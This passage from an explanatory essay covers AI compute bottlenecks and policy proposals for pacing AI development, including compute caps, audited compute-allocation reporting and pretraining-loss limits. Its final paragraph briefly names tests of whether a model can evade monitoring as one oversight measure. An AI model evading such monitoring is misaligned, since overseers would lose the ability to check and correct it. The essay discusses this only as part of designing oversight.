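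Chip shortages are harder to get around, because a company cannot quickly build its own chip factory. The interview *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* predicts that memory and processor chips will limit AI by 2030 and that fast memory will become severely scarce. One site can still get its two million chips by outbidding others, but the industry as a whole cannot get more chips that way. Customers already notice the shortage of computing capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and that paying users were running into limits and outages.

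Opinions differ most on whether financing is a bottleneck. The Information reports an industry view that capital has become the main one. It cites a projection of 156 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030, which would cost nearly $7 trillion, or about $1.75 trillion a year over four years. The four largest US cloud companies expected to spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at Anthropic's plans and finds financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

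Both can be right, because they concern different years. The richest companies could afford a single $200 billion site, but total investment cannot keep doubling. Epoch AI puts US investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, and four more annual doublings would take it to 22%. Spending by five large cloud companies was also on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they increasingly depend on lenders and investors. Money could well become the tightest limit before 2030, and a fall in AI companies' revenue would make that happen sooner.

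Companies start new sites before they finish the old ones, so build time limits the pace of frontier AI less than it might seem. It mainly determines how much capacity will be available in the near future. Most of the largest sites that will open in 2027 are already under construction, whatever happens to demand that year.

Of these limits, failures matter least. A machine that loses 20% of its time to them is still useful, and at the current rate of growth its owner can make up the loss with about two months of expansion. Failures could matter more on much larger machines if a single fault still stopped every chip.

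### Slowing AI by limiting compute

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic then proposed that companies publish how they divide their compute, which it called "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and public documents to track an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. It estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

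The simplest rule would limit the operations in any one training run. Kaplan's disclosure shows that a limit of 10^26 would have stopped few of the Claude models released in 2026. A lower limit would help only for a time, because algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, then 18 months from now a run the size of Apertus 70B's could produce what takes 10^26 operations today. If they improve only 1.9-fold a year, reaching that point would take more than four years. Governments would have to know which rate is right to set the limit, and the estimates are far apart.

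Hidden training runs are a related worry. The commenter backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would make algorithmic advances public and assumes that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Epoch AI starts to track most sites at 100 megawatts because smaller ones are hard to find, and a run of 10^26 operations needs only 54 megawatts. Another commenter concludes that a pause could not last as long as Plan A assumes.

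Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the most capable models need. If training one took 3×10^26 operations, and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 operations to match it and more to match its successors. This is a fair point about the next year or two, but it gets weaker with every improvement in the algorithms, particularly under an agreement that makes them public.

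A cap on the power or chips of a single site would be easier to check from outside, but the earlier calculation suggests that a year's progress would then take perhaps only 16 to 20 months. Companies would respond by building more sites and linking them. To slow progress much further, a cap would have to cover each company's total compute, including what it rents. That would also restrict ordinary customers, who use a growing share of that compute.

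Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, try to avoid this problem by limiting the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours used, the person or agent that started it, and its code or data.
2. It sorts the jobs into research that improves capabilities, other research, service to customers, and idle time.
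3. It publishes the totals, for instance every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and customers get 51%. By Greenblatt's equation, that cut, to 30% of the former research compute, would slow software progress to 58% of its pace if labour stayed the same. If AI agents did all of the research and ran on the same limited chips, labour would fall too, and the pace could drop to 30%. Limiting research compute would slow progress more than freezing the largest site, and it targets the experiments that produce better algorithms. Companies would also have more computing power to sell, so they might resist this limit less than a cap on growth.

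Deciding what counts is difficult. A company could label capabilities work as safety research, run it on someone else's chips, or train on the answers its model gives to customers. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is serving customers or testing a new algorithm, so satellites cannot help, and auditors would need access to the company's internal records.

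OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit on results instead of inputs. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Such a limit covers gains from algorithms as well as chips, but not gains from reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's figures, a limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) would still include the measure alongside other limits, though they add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game it.

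Kaplan prefers a combination of capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. None of these requires counting operations. Compute records would still be a useful check, since a company that reports slow research while its research chips run at full load would need to explain the discrepancy.
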